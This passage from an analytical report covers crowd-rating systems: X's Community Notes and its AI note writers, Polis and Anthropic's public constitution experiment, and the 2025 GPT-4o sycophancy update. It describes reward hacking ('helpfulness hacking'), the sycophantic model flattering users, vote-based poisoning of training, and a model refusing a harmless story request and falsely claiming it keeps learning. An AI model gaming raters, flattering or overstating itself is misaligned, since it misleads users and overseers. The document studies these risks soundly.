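The notes that do appear are more often on posts from the right. *Turns out Community Notes are also "biased"* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported on a preprint that found X's notes disproportionately labeled Republican posts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern in the US. Among posts with at least one proposed note, 12.9 percent of posts by right-leaning authors received a Helpful note, compared with 8.3 percent by left-leaning authors. Right-leaning authors also wrote 58 percent of the posts with proposed notes, so they accounted for roughly two thirds of the posts with Helpful notes.

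One explanation is that right-leaning accounts post more misleading claims. Another is that left-leaning contributors are more active in writing or rating notes. Bridging limits the effect of such a difference, because a note generally can't appear without some approval from right-leaning raters. Nudo and colleagues also found that the most active raters leaned Republican. But contributors choose which posts to check, so a difference in effort could still affect the totals.

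Deletions are a third possibility, because the comparison covers only posts that were still online. Authors had deleted 33.4 percent of posts with a Helpful note, compared with 15.1 percent of other posts with proposed notes. Left-leaning authors may delete corrected posts more readily. If right-leaning authors deleted a fifth of their corrected posts, left-leaning authors would have to delete about half of theirs for deletions to explain the whole gap. That difference would be large, so deletions probably explain only part of the gap.

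Deletions could also have inflated NewsGuard's figure if its researchers looked only at posts still online. At the same deletion rates, counting the deleted posts would lower it only slightly, from 93.1 to about 91 percent.

### Agreement and truth

Agreement between opponents is useful evidence that a note is accurate, but accurate notes can fail to win agreement, as the 51 corrections in Los Angeles did. Notes can also win agreement without correcting anything, as some did on Meta's platforms. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) covers 6,519 notes displayed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the midterms. About a quarter were about US politics, and many of the notes offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. Meta doesn't publish the notes that failed, so outsiders can't calculate how many election corrections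 it left hidden.

X could display more election corrections by requiring less agreement. A note that 90 percent of one side and 20 percent of the other find helpful has a score of 0.25 and a viewpoint factor 0.7 away from zero. To show it, X would have to lower the display threshold from 0.40 to 0.25 and raise the limit on the factor from 0.5 to 0.7. A false note with the same pattern of support would then appear too, and a partisan brigade could supply most of that support. Requiring agreement between the sides stops one side from promoting a lie but also lets one side block a correction, because the algorithm uses only the ratings, which can be identical in both cases.

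Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as the county's vote count. DiResta supports using notes alongside professional fact-checking, and argues that under Twitter's 2020 policy, staff would probably have checked the Los Angeles claim against the official record and labeled the posts. DiResta acknowledges that many people who believed the rumor would have dismissed the label as biased, but undecided readers would at least have seen a correction.

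## Training AI note writers on community ratings

Both sides may accept a disputed correction if someone words it better or finds a better source. Language models can draft notes in minutes, and Community Notes ratings record in detail which notes people have accepted. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed a system in which people and language models both write notes, only people rate them, and the ratings are used to train the models to write better ones. Three of the nine researchers were working on Community Notes at X.

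They kept AI out of the rating because they thought people's trust in a note depends on who approved it rather than who drafted it. They also expected human writers to do better than AI on breaking news, niche subjects and judging how readers would interpret a post.

### From predicted ratings to a reward

The researchers call their training method reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, which learns from citations of scientific papers.)

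Training a model this way requires scoring far more drafts than volunteers could rate, so RLCF starts with a reward model that predicts how several kinds of rater, with different viewpoints, would each rate a draft. The system then calculates the note score that those ratings would produce and uses it as the reward.

Suppose three quarters of raters are at −0.5 on the viewpoint axis and the rest are at +0.5. As in the earlier examples, μ and leniency add up to 0.3, and the calculation ignores regularization.

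| Draft | Predicted approval at −0.5 | Predicted approval at +0.5 | Pooled average | Predicted note score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 95% | 35% | 80% | 0.35 |
| Careful | 75% | 70% | 74% | 0.43 |

A reward model trained on pooled preferences would favor the blunt draft, because most raters are on the side that likes it. Ordinary RLHF has this problem and often relies on a small group of labelers who compare pairs of answers. RLCF would favor the careful draft, the only one that would pass the display threshold of 0.40.

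RLCF's weak point is that it rewards the writer based on predicted ratings from simulated raters, so the writer can also gain by exploiting errors in those predictions. If the reward model overestimates how much one side likes links to government websites, the writer will learn to add such links whether or not they support the note. Li and colleagues also warn that a simple version would settle on safe, bland notes, and they suggest an extra reward for new styles or lines of research. Their paper proposes RLCF but doesn't test it.

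### What X has built

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and four colleagues, all on the Community Notes team, describe the system as of June 2026 in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

To gain admission, an AI writer submits notes that raters don't see, and X checks the latest 50. At least 95 percent must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98 percent free of harassment and abuse. X also scores the notes with ClaimOpinion, a small language model that it trained on past ratings to predict whether people will find a note helpful. At least 30 percent must score above the 20th percentile of Helpful notes, and no more than 30 percent may score below the 5th percentile. None of these checks tests whether a note is true. Of 65 accounts that started the process, 32 went on to publish notes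 for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

X then limits how many notes each AI writer can submit, based on its hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes

The main hit-rate calculation excludes notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict. A hit rate of 5 percent allows an AI writer about 15 notes a day, 10 percent allows 50, and 20 percent allows the maximum of 500. Under the same calculation, 10.4 percent of human-written notes become Helpful and 9.0 percent become Not Helpful, and the difference gives a hit rate of 1.4 percent. An AI writer with that rate could submit about five notes a day.

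X also runs its own AI writer, the Community Writer. One model picks posts that are likely to get a Helpful note. Two versions of X's language model, Grok, then research each post and draft up to three notes apiece, and ClaimOpinion selects the best draft from each version. Several other models reject drafts that look likely to fail. Once a note is up for rating, another model checks its ratings every minute and withdraws the note if it seems unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

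Community ratings therefore influence almost every stage, but only some of that influence comes through training the writer. One of the two Grok versions, CN Grok, was trained further on Community Notes data to write notes people find helpful. The other, Grok 4.20, works from detailed instructions. Miller and colleagues don't say whether CN Grok's training used reinforcement learning, or whether its reward was a note score predicted from the ratings of different kinds of raters. X has therefore adopted the general idea of learning from community ratings, but may not use RLCF as Li and colleagues described it. Miller and colleagues also don't report how CN Grok's notes compared with Grok 4.20's, so it's unclear how much the training helped.

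Outside developers would have trouble filling this gap, because X prohibits them from using its content to train or fine-tune foundation models.

### AI writers took over quickly

In the fall of 2025, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 percent of the notes displayed each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of displayed notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. In June, X's Community Writer alone wrote 52 percent of the notes that became Helpful. It runs on several accounts, so some of the eight that Indicator counted probably belonged to X.

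The number of Helpful notes per day rose by 86 percent in about a year. Users' votes still decide which notes appear, as X emphasizes, but X's own software now writes most of the notes that pass.

### How AI notes compare with human ones

The R Street Institute compared 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts with 392,451 notes by people, from September 2025 through March 2026. Of the AI notes, 18.0 percent became Helpful, compared with 8.9 percent of the human notes. For political notes, the figures were 15.8 percent for AI and 5.7 percent for people.

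This comparison is somewhat unfair to human writers. Of their notes, 18 percent argued that a post was fine, and such notes can't appear. Without them, the human rate could be as high as 10.8 percent. AI writers also choose from posts that users have already flagged, where a note is more likely to succeed, while people can write about any post.

Li and Bakker (2026) reduced this problem in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* by comparing notes on the same posts. They ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 through January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, which also received 1,332 notes from people. They had 108,169 ratings of these notes from 42,521 raters.

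Thirteen percent of the AI writer's notes became Helpful, compared with 18 percent of human notes, but the AI writer was at a disadvantage. X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so human notes usually came first. On posts with both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes were older than the AI note. The typical AI note also collected fewer ratings than the typical human note (22 compared with 51), and regularization lowers the score of a note with fewer ratings.

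Li and Bakker dealt with this in two ways. They first compared individual ratings on Community Notes' scale from 0 to 1. They sorted raters into three groups by viewpoint factor and estimated that neutral and left-leaning raters rated AI notes about 0.10 higher, but right-leaning raters only about 0.01 higher. They describe the AI notes as more popular across the political spectrum, which is true on average but makes the result sound more even than it is. In the simple two-sided example, where the note score depends on the average of the two sides, gains of 0.10 and 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.05.

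They also recalculated note scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The difference in how many became Helpful was not statistically significant, partly because this method left few ratings per note. The method also can't remove every effect of timing, since nobody knows which note each person read first, and that note may have changed how they judged the next.

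This is decent evidence that AI-written notes can match or slightly beat the average human note, but it doesn't support RLCF, because Li and Bakker prompted ready-made models without training them on the ratings.

### When people suggest changes to an AI draft

In February 2026, X added collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to ratings and written suggestions. This feedback changes the individual note but doesn't retrain the model. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) examines all 19,146 versions of these notes through May 5, on 10,600 posts.

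About 40 percent of the suggestions disputed a claim, and 21 percent were about whether the post needed a note. Grok adopted 38 percent of suggestions that criticized a source, but only about 1 percent of those that expressed the rater's values. On average, the last version of a note scored higher than the first, and notes with more revisions improved more.

Some of that improvement may have had other causes. There was no comparison group of notes that Grok revised without suggestions, and a later draft can benefit from new facts about a developing story. Notes with low initial scores improved the most, as one would expect if some had been unlucky with their first few raters. The most interesting result for bridging, though it comes from only 285 revisions, is that notes improved less when Grok adopted suggestions from people with extreme viewpoint factors.

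Only 1.8 percent of collaborative notes became Helpful, compared with 14.1 percent of other AI notes and 9.0 percent of human notes in the same period. The main problem seems to be a shortage of raters. X treats each revision as a new note, and only 41 percent of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, but a note generally needs at least ten ratings to become Helpful.

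### Persuasive notes that aren't accurate

Li and colleagues worried that models trained for high note scores would learn "helpfulness hacking," or writing polished notes that raters like but that aren't true. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give some reason to take this risk seriously. They taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that their grader preferred one thing and their users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more often. The experiment didn't involve Community Notes, but a note writer would be graded on a prediction of what raters like, and raters can be wrong.

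Evaluations of AI notes mostly measure how people rated them, which can't reveal a false note that people liked, but the reasons raters gave are still informative. In Li and Bakker's data, critics of AI notes were less likely than critics of human notes to call them biased (15 percent compared with 22 percent) or poorly sourced, but about equally likely to call them incorrect (24 and 23 percent). R Street found that "incorrect" appeared in 32 percent of the negative ratings of both kinds of note. Because AI notes received fewer negative ratings, that was about 10 percent of all ratings of AI notes and 11 percent of all ratings of human notes. Raters therefore saw a clearer advantage for AI writers in tone than in accuracy.

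The false note that dated a recent protest video to 2017, which Senator Ted Cruz repeated, came from an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle. The account had published 1,143 notes since September 1, according to *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025). Columbia Journalism Review also found AI notes written as if Donald Trump were not serving a second term. Raters do catch some errors, and they approved none of these notes, but the mistakes were easy to spot. A subtle error with a respectable-looking source would be harder to catch, and X's software now looks for the qualities that make a note seem trustworthy.

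The Community Writer has one check aimed more directly at accuracy. If a note says that a picture or video is old or out of context, a model compares screenshots of the post and the cited source, looking for an exact match. This should prevent some errors, but only on posts with images or video.

### Bland notes and departing volunteers

There is some evidence that AI notes have a recognizable style. R Street found that their median length was 363 characters, compared with 245 for human notes, and that raters were less likely to criticize them as opinionated. But these averages don't show whether AI notes are becoming more alike. Every AI writer has to satisfy ClaimOpinion to be admitted, and the Community Writer also uses it to choose between drafts, so AI notes seem likely to become somewhat more alike.

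AI writers also take posts too literally, which is a more obvious fault. In R Street's data, raters called the note unnecessary in about half of their negative ratings of AI notes, compared with 42 percent for human notes. One AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke.

It is harder to tell whether AI is driving volunteers away. People wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month throughout R Street's study, while AI's share rose from 0.2 to 12.7 percent. Volunteers were also losing interest before AI writers arrived. Of the people who wrote their first note in January 2024, 67 percent wrote another within four months, compared with 54 percent of those who started in February 2025, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*.

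R Street's data end before AI writers produced half of the displayed notes, so they can't rule out a later effect. In June, 42 percent of posts with a Helpful note had no human-written note. Miller and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. That may be true, but the data would look the same if people had given up because an AI kept getting there first. When the Community Writer and someone else both wrote notes on a post, the Community Writer was first 60 percent of the time. People still matter for coverage, since 30 percent of posts with a Helpful note had no AI-written note.

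### More notes than people can rate

Rater overload was probably the easiest risk to foresee, because software can write notes much faster than volunteers can read them. In June 2026, 54 percent of the notes with Needs More Ratings status had fewer than ten ratings, so they had little chance of appearing no matter how good they were.

X's quotas and automatic withdrawals seem to help. The Community Writer produced 41 percent of proposed notes, but its notes received 22 percent of all ratings, about 40 percent as many per note as everyone else's notes. In R Street's data, verdicts also came faster as AI writing grew. However, Miller and colleagues don't report whether human-written notes now receive fewer ratings than before.

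AI notes can still waste a lot of time. In seven months, raters marked AI notes as not needed 277,282 times. At R Street's estimate of a minute and a half per rating, that is about 6,900 hours of volunteer work.

R Street suggests showing raters notes from writers with good records first, and estimates that rating 7,040 neglected AI notes would have produced 6,193 more Helpful ones. This is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that notes people ignored would do as well as notes that attracted enough ratings for a verdict. More raters also wouldn't resolve disagreement between raters, which by R Street's count kept about two thirds of the AI notes left at Needs More Ratings from getting a verdict. An AI writer may word a correction more neutrally, but that won't persuade people who have already decided to reject it.

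### When a brigade's votes shape later notes

If a brigade votes down a human-written note, the direct damage is usually limited to that note and perhaps its author's standing. When ratings also guide an AI writer, the same votes can affect the AI's notes on other posts, including notes the brigade never saw.

Hostile raters could suppress accurate AI-written notes without any retraining. The Community Writer may withdraw a note after three ratings if its model is confident enough that the note will fail. Three hostile accounts that voted quickly might remove an accurate note before other people had rated it. The withdrawn note then joins a list of 100 recent failures that another model uses when deciding whether to reject new drafts. That model is instructed to reject only drafts that repeat a specific pattern from past failures, but a group that voted down every correction of one false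 claim would create such a pattern.

Hostile votes can also lower an AI writer's daily note limit. If three of its last five verdicts are Not Helpful, X cuts the limit to five notes a day, even if the writer had previously qualified for 500. The Community Writer can often avoid such verdicts by withdrawing notes early, but that gives the first few votes even more influence.

Training could prolong the damage from brigading. The model that chooses posts learns from which earlier posts received Helpful notes, and its inputs include how notes on the same account's posts have done. Suppose a group like the five accounts in the UK election kept voting down notes on one politician's posts. The model could learn that notes on this politician rarely succeed and start skipping the politician's new posts. Fewer notes would then go up for rating, leaving less new evidence to correct the mistake. Honest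 partisan deadlock could have the same effect, and it is much more common than brigading.

Several things limit how much a brigade can influence AI note writers. X doesn't apply the post-selection model to the posts that users request notes for most, and people can still write notes on any post. A handful of votes should make little difference to a model trained on many notes, unless the attackers concentrate on a subject or account with few other examples. If the training uses final note statuses, bridging and the reputation filter will already have weakened some attacks. But a model trained on a brigade's votes would need retraining once X discovers the brigade, whereas X can correct a note's score by dropping those votes and recalculating it.

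Attackers might also try to promote a certain kind of note. X normally keeps ratings private for 48 hours, but it gives successful AI writers live counts for their own notes, grouped into three categories by the raters' viewpoints. Someone who ran such a writer and a set of fake accounts could see which side's approval a note still lacked. The writer would first need at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes in 90 days, so it would have to be a fairly good fact-checker.

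Miller and colleagues didn't test how the Community Writer responds to manipulated ratings, and neither did Li and Bakker, De and colleagues, or R Street, so the size of the effect is unclear. Researchers could measure it by adding hostile votes to a copy of the data, retraining the models, and counting how many accurate notes they no longer write or they withdraw. X has published the training code for the models that choose posts and withdraw notes, so those two should be the easiest to test.

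## Choosing an AI model's principles with Polis

A developer can also ask the public to vote on written principles for an AI model, then train the model on the ones voters approve instead of on thousands of individual ratings. Anthropic tried this in 2023 using Polis, an opinion tool that, like Community Notes, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

### How Polis sorts people into groups

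In a Polis conversation, people write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's. They see one statement at a time and cannot reply, which makes it harder to drag the discussion off topic. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the tool's first large test in national policy, a 2015 consultation in Taiwan about Uber. After moderators removed some statements and Polis dropped people who cast fewer than seven votes, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained. Participants split into supporters and opponents of Uber, but both sides strongly favored requiring liability insurance.

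Polis finds the groups using only the votes. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most people vote on only some statements, so Polis fills each gap with that statement's average vote. A statistical method called principal component analysis then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, on which people who voted alike are close together.

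Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people with few votes toward the center of the map. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the center by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that the person voted on. For someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements, this doubles the distance.

Finally, Polis divides the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that makes the groups most compact and clearly separated. Community Notes uses matrix factorization to place raters along a continuous line, but Polis puts each person in exactly one group, even someone close to a border.

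### Multiplying the groups' approval rates

For each statement, Polis estimates every group's approval rate as

(agree + 1) / (votes + 2)

and multiplies the rates together. The result is the statement's group-informed consensus. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half before anyone has voted and smooth it when there are few votes. Two "agree" votes out of two, for example, give 0.75 instead of 1.

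Suppose two groups of 100 people vote on a statement, and everyone votes. If 90 people in the first group and 80 in the second approve it, its score is 91/102 × 81/102, or about 0.71. If 99 in the first group and 10 in the second approve it, its score is about 0.11, although 54.5 percent of all voters approve.

| Statement | Group 1 approval | Group 2 approval | All voters | Group-informed consensus |
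|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad support | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 85% | 0.71 |
| One-sided support | 99 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 54.5% | 0.11 |
| One-sided, with 900 more supporters in group 1 | 999 of 1,000 | 10 of 100 | 91.7% | 0.11 |
| One-sided, with 100 more supporters in group 2 | 99 of 100 | 110 of 200 | 69.7% | 0.54 |

The 900 extra supporters barely raise the score because the first group's rate was already close to its maximum of 1. They can't change the second group's rate of 0.108, so the score can't exceed 0.108.

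Accounts placed inside the second group can raise its approval rate, which is another form of fabricated agreement. This takes fewer accounts when the group is small. Raising the rate to one half takes 80 new supporters if the group has 100 members and 10 of them approve, but only eight if it has 10 members and one approves.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, has a model critique and revise its own answers according to a list of written principles called a constitution. This reduces the need for human ratings. Anthropic had compiled its own list from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to see whether members of the public could supply the principles instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the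 results.

The researchers worked with a survey company to recruit 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. To qualify, people had to say they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The questions listed AI among other topics, such as food and TikTok, so applicants couldn't easily guess which answers would get them in. Pilots without this filter had attracted more spam. But the filter excluded people who weren't following AI, so the panel was less representative than its demographics suggest.

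The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the conversation. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own, and they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfill, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements. Polis divided the participants into groups of 708 and 386.

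The researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and accepted public statements, in order of group-informed consensus, until they had the same number of ideas. This put the cutoff at 0.723. To pass, a statement needed about 85 percent approval in each group, or higher approval in one to make up for lower approval in the other. The broadly supported statement in the example above would have narrowly missed the cutoff.

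After merging similar statements, the researchers reworded each one as an instruction for choosing between two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished constitution had 75 principles. About half of its concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution, but it put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

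### How the public model compared with the standard one

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School math (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

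The Elo scores summarize which model's answers people preferred. Huang and colleagues describe the two models as equivalent, although the standard model's lead on harmlessness narrowly reached statistical significance. A 22-point lead means winning only about 53 percent of comparisons.

The clearest difference was on a test of social stereotypes, where the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. On a test based on opinion surveys, it reflected the views of Americans across the political spectrum less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give opinions.

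This is fairly good evidence that the public constitution reduced bias on that test, but it doesn't show that bridging helped. The researchers didn't train a third model on the statements with the highest overall approval, and those might have been almost the same statements that bridging selected. On the median statement, the shares of agree and disagree votes differed by 75 percentage points, so there was often little conflict for bridging to resolve.

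They also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how well a model trained this way follows a specific principle. Huang and colleagues' sample answers suggest that it sometimes did, with mixed results. The public model, whose constitution included a principle favoring the least scary response, refused a request for a very scary story about death. It also claimed to be designed to keep learning and improving, apparently because another principle favored answers that showed learning from mistakes. The standard model correctly said it couldn't do that.

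### What a recruited panel prevents

The recruited panel was probably a stronger defense against brigading than the consensus formula. A campaign that included one in a thousand US adults would have about 260,000 members, but only one would be expected on a panel of 1,002. This assumes that the survey company's pool of respondents resembles the population and that its checks work, though paid respondents can still lie to get in.

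An open link would have removed this protection, because a group could have shared it with all its members. Extra accounts would also have taken almost no effort to create. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, a study of 119 Polis conversations, Gelauff (2026) explains that Polis counts participants by browser cookie, so a person who clears their cookies may count as several people. This could be why the two groups in Anthropic's experiment had 1,094 members in total, 92 more than the number of people recruited.

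In an open conversation, the formula would still have stopped a brigade in one group from promoting its own statements, but it would have made blocking other people's statements much easier. Suppose 300 new accounts join the 1,002 participants and vote against every popular statement, so similarly that Polis makes them a third group. The score of a statement with 90 percent approval in each of the original groups would fall from about 0.81 to less than 0.01. Its approval among all voters would fall only from 90 to 69 percent.

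The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, wanted even one small, united group to be able to keep a statement from scoring highly. This protects real minorities, but the formula gives the same power to 300 accounts run by one person. A recruited panel makes this veto safer because such a group of accounts is much harder to get onto the panel. X's population sampling is a compromise, since it randomly selects people who have already joined.

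A brigade in an open conversation could also keep people from seeing a new statement. Polis shows statements more often if early voters agreed with them. Using the formula that Gelauff found in its code, a statement with ten "agree" votes gets 121 times the priority of one with ten "disagree" votes, if they are otherwise equal. A few accounts that voted quickly could therefore bury a statement before most participants had a chance to judge it. (A bug turned this feature off between March 2025 and July 2026.)

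One advantage of a written constitution over training directly on ratings is that staff can read 75 principles before training starts and question any that look planted. It is much harder to see how a few hundred hostile votes have changed a reward model.

### Who selects and words the principles

That review gives staff a lot of power, as does every earlier step. Huang and colleagues kept about 24 percent of the statements submitted. In Gelauff's data, the people running conversations approved about 38 percent of participants' statements. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis relies on moderators being benevolent, since they could introduce bias by removing statements on certain topics.

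As precautions, Huang and colleagues set the moderation rules in advance, had three people independently merge duplicate statements before agreeing on a version, and published the data. Seven of their 21 starting statements came from Anthropic's constitution, but they argue that this made little difference because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them.

Merging duplicate statements is a judgment call that affects how much weight each subject gets. The researchers merged ten statements about objectivity into four, which reduced the weight of a subject that participants had raised repeatedly. But if they had kept every duplicate, a group could have promoted its favorite idea by submitting it ten times.

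Bridging also favors vague statements, because hardly anyone objects to them. The public constitution includes instructions to choose the response with "the most good qualities," the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "most acceptable." These instructions are almost useless for choosing between two answers, since people who disagree about the answers will also disagree about which one is acceptable.

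More specific statements often failed. One was that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither won enough support in both groups, so the constitution leaves the question open. When users ask about it, the model's answer depends on the rest of its training. The researchers also let the model decide what to do when two accepted principles conflict.

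### Groups that shift with the data

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Group-informed consensus weakens this objection, but a minority gets a veto only if Polis recognizes it as a separate group.

Suppose 50 members of the smaller group in Anthropic's experiment reject a statement, while the other 336 approve it, as do 90 percent of the larger group. The statement scores about 0.78 and enters the constitution. If Polis had put those 50 people in their own group, the statement would have scored about 0.02 with the same votes.

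The number of groups is not very stable. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so the outcome can depend on the order of the votes. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number matched the one Polis had reported in 70 of 112 conversations. It was higher in 33 and lower in nine. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are better, but the number of groups affects the scores. A statement with 85 percent approval in every group scores 0.72 if there are two groups and 0.44 if there are five.

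Missing votes also make the ranking less reliable. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) took complete approval votes from surveys during two French presidential elections and hid some of them to see how much the rankings changed. The Polis ranking became noticeably less accurate when fewer than half the votes were visible. When they hid votes to imitate how Polis chooses what to show people, and few votes were visible, the ranking tended to run in the opposite direction from the true one.

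Anthropic's participants filled in at most about 14 percent of the vote table, so the ranking of the statements may have been quite noisy. However, an election with 12 or 16 candidates is a poor model for 275 statements that mostly had broad support.

Even with complete votes, the method can give odd results. In the 2007 election data, it ranked the centrist François Bayrou 11th of 12 candidates, although 47 percent of voters approved of him. Multiplying approval rates can also favor uneven support. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve a statement, and the 100 are split into groups of 70 and 30. If approval is 60 percent in both groups, the score without smoothing is 0.36. If everyone in the smaller group approves but only 30 people in the larger one do, the score rises to 0.43.

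Blair and colleagues propose dividing participants in many ways instead of one. For each of the other statements, they split people into those who approved it and those who didn't, measure how well the statement being scored did on both sides, and average the results. Their rankings held up much better when votes were missing. The method also removes the single grouping step that a brigade could exploit to get its own veto. But it still infers disagreement from votes, so a brigade could still fabricate agreement.

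Another option is to fix the groups in advance. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) used age, gender, religion, race and political party, and scored each response by its lowest approval rate in any group. Under this rule, accounts can't create a new group by voting alike, but their owners could lie about their demographics. Someone also has to decide which groups deserve a veto.

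### What AI developers did next

The experiment had a modest effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains what Claude is and how it should behave. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as wanting models to apply broad principles instead of mechanically following specific rules. Such a document would be harder to assemble from separate one-sentence statements because its parts depend on each other.

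OpenAI has also asked the public for input, but without Polis. It mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people in February 2025 and published a larger account that August. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 recruited participants in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model instructed to apply its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time and differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

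Ranking actual answers avoids some of the vagueness of the public constitution, because people can't approve of "good qualities" without saying which answer has them. But OpenAI chose the prompts. Researchers and AI models then turned the rankings into proposed rule changes, and OpenAI accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

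OpenAI looked for preferences that its participants shared, but it describes no bridging score that rewards agreement between opposed groups. Its protection against brigading therefore came from recruiting the participants and reviewing the results. In its 2025 account, OpenAI acknowledged that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggested that future work could define several defaults for people with different values. In March 2026, it said it was still investing in collective alignment.

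## Combining users' ratings of chatbot answers

OpenAI's recruited participants each reviewed a handful of prompts. Ordinary chatbot users supply far more feedback, for free, by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer. But anyone with an account can vote, so a developer who trains a model on these votes faces the same risks as a shop that averages star ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

Thumbs-up votes can mislead a developer even when nobody is attacking. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

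OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals and gives each one a weight. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted votes, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If votes have a tenth of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63, but the flattering answer scores higher if votes have more than a third.

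OpenAI thinks the votes, together with the update's changes to how the model used memory and newer data, weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. This is fairly good evidence that live votes can push a model in a bad direction, but it doesn't show how much of the change in behavior they caused.

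Before the release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions.

Bridging and rater reputation would probably have missed the problem too. People on the left and the right both enjoy flattery, so a flattering answer can win sincere approval from both. Most of the users who clicked thumbs up were also honest and had nothing suspicious in their records.

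Deliberate manipulation is a separate risk. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user with no special access could use prompts and votes to make lasting changes to a model trained on feedback. The changes affected everyone who used the model and included false financial news. A developer therefore needs to limit each user's influence on training as well as defend against groups.

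### One answer, one rater

Several people rate the same note on X, but a chatbot's answer usually gets at most one rating, because only the person who asked sees it.

Bridging separates an item's quality from its raters' viewpoints and leniency by comparing their ratings, and it can't do this when each answer has only one rater. It also can't work out the users' viewpoints, because two people who never rate the same answer can neither agree nor disagree.

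If 1,000 users each rated 20 answers that no one else rated, the Community Notes model would have to estimate 42,001 numbers from 20,000 ratings. That is less than half a rating per number, compared with about six in the Birdwatch data.

Training datasets often have the same gap. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared two well-known public collections of human preferences, HH and PRISM. HH has 169,352 comparisons between answers and PRISM has 27,172, but in both, only one person judged each prompt.

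### Getting several people to judge the same answer

The most direct solution is to show many people the same prompts and answers. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, did this for part of a dataset called Community Alignment. The full dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries, and at least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 shared prompts.

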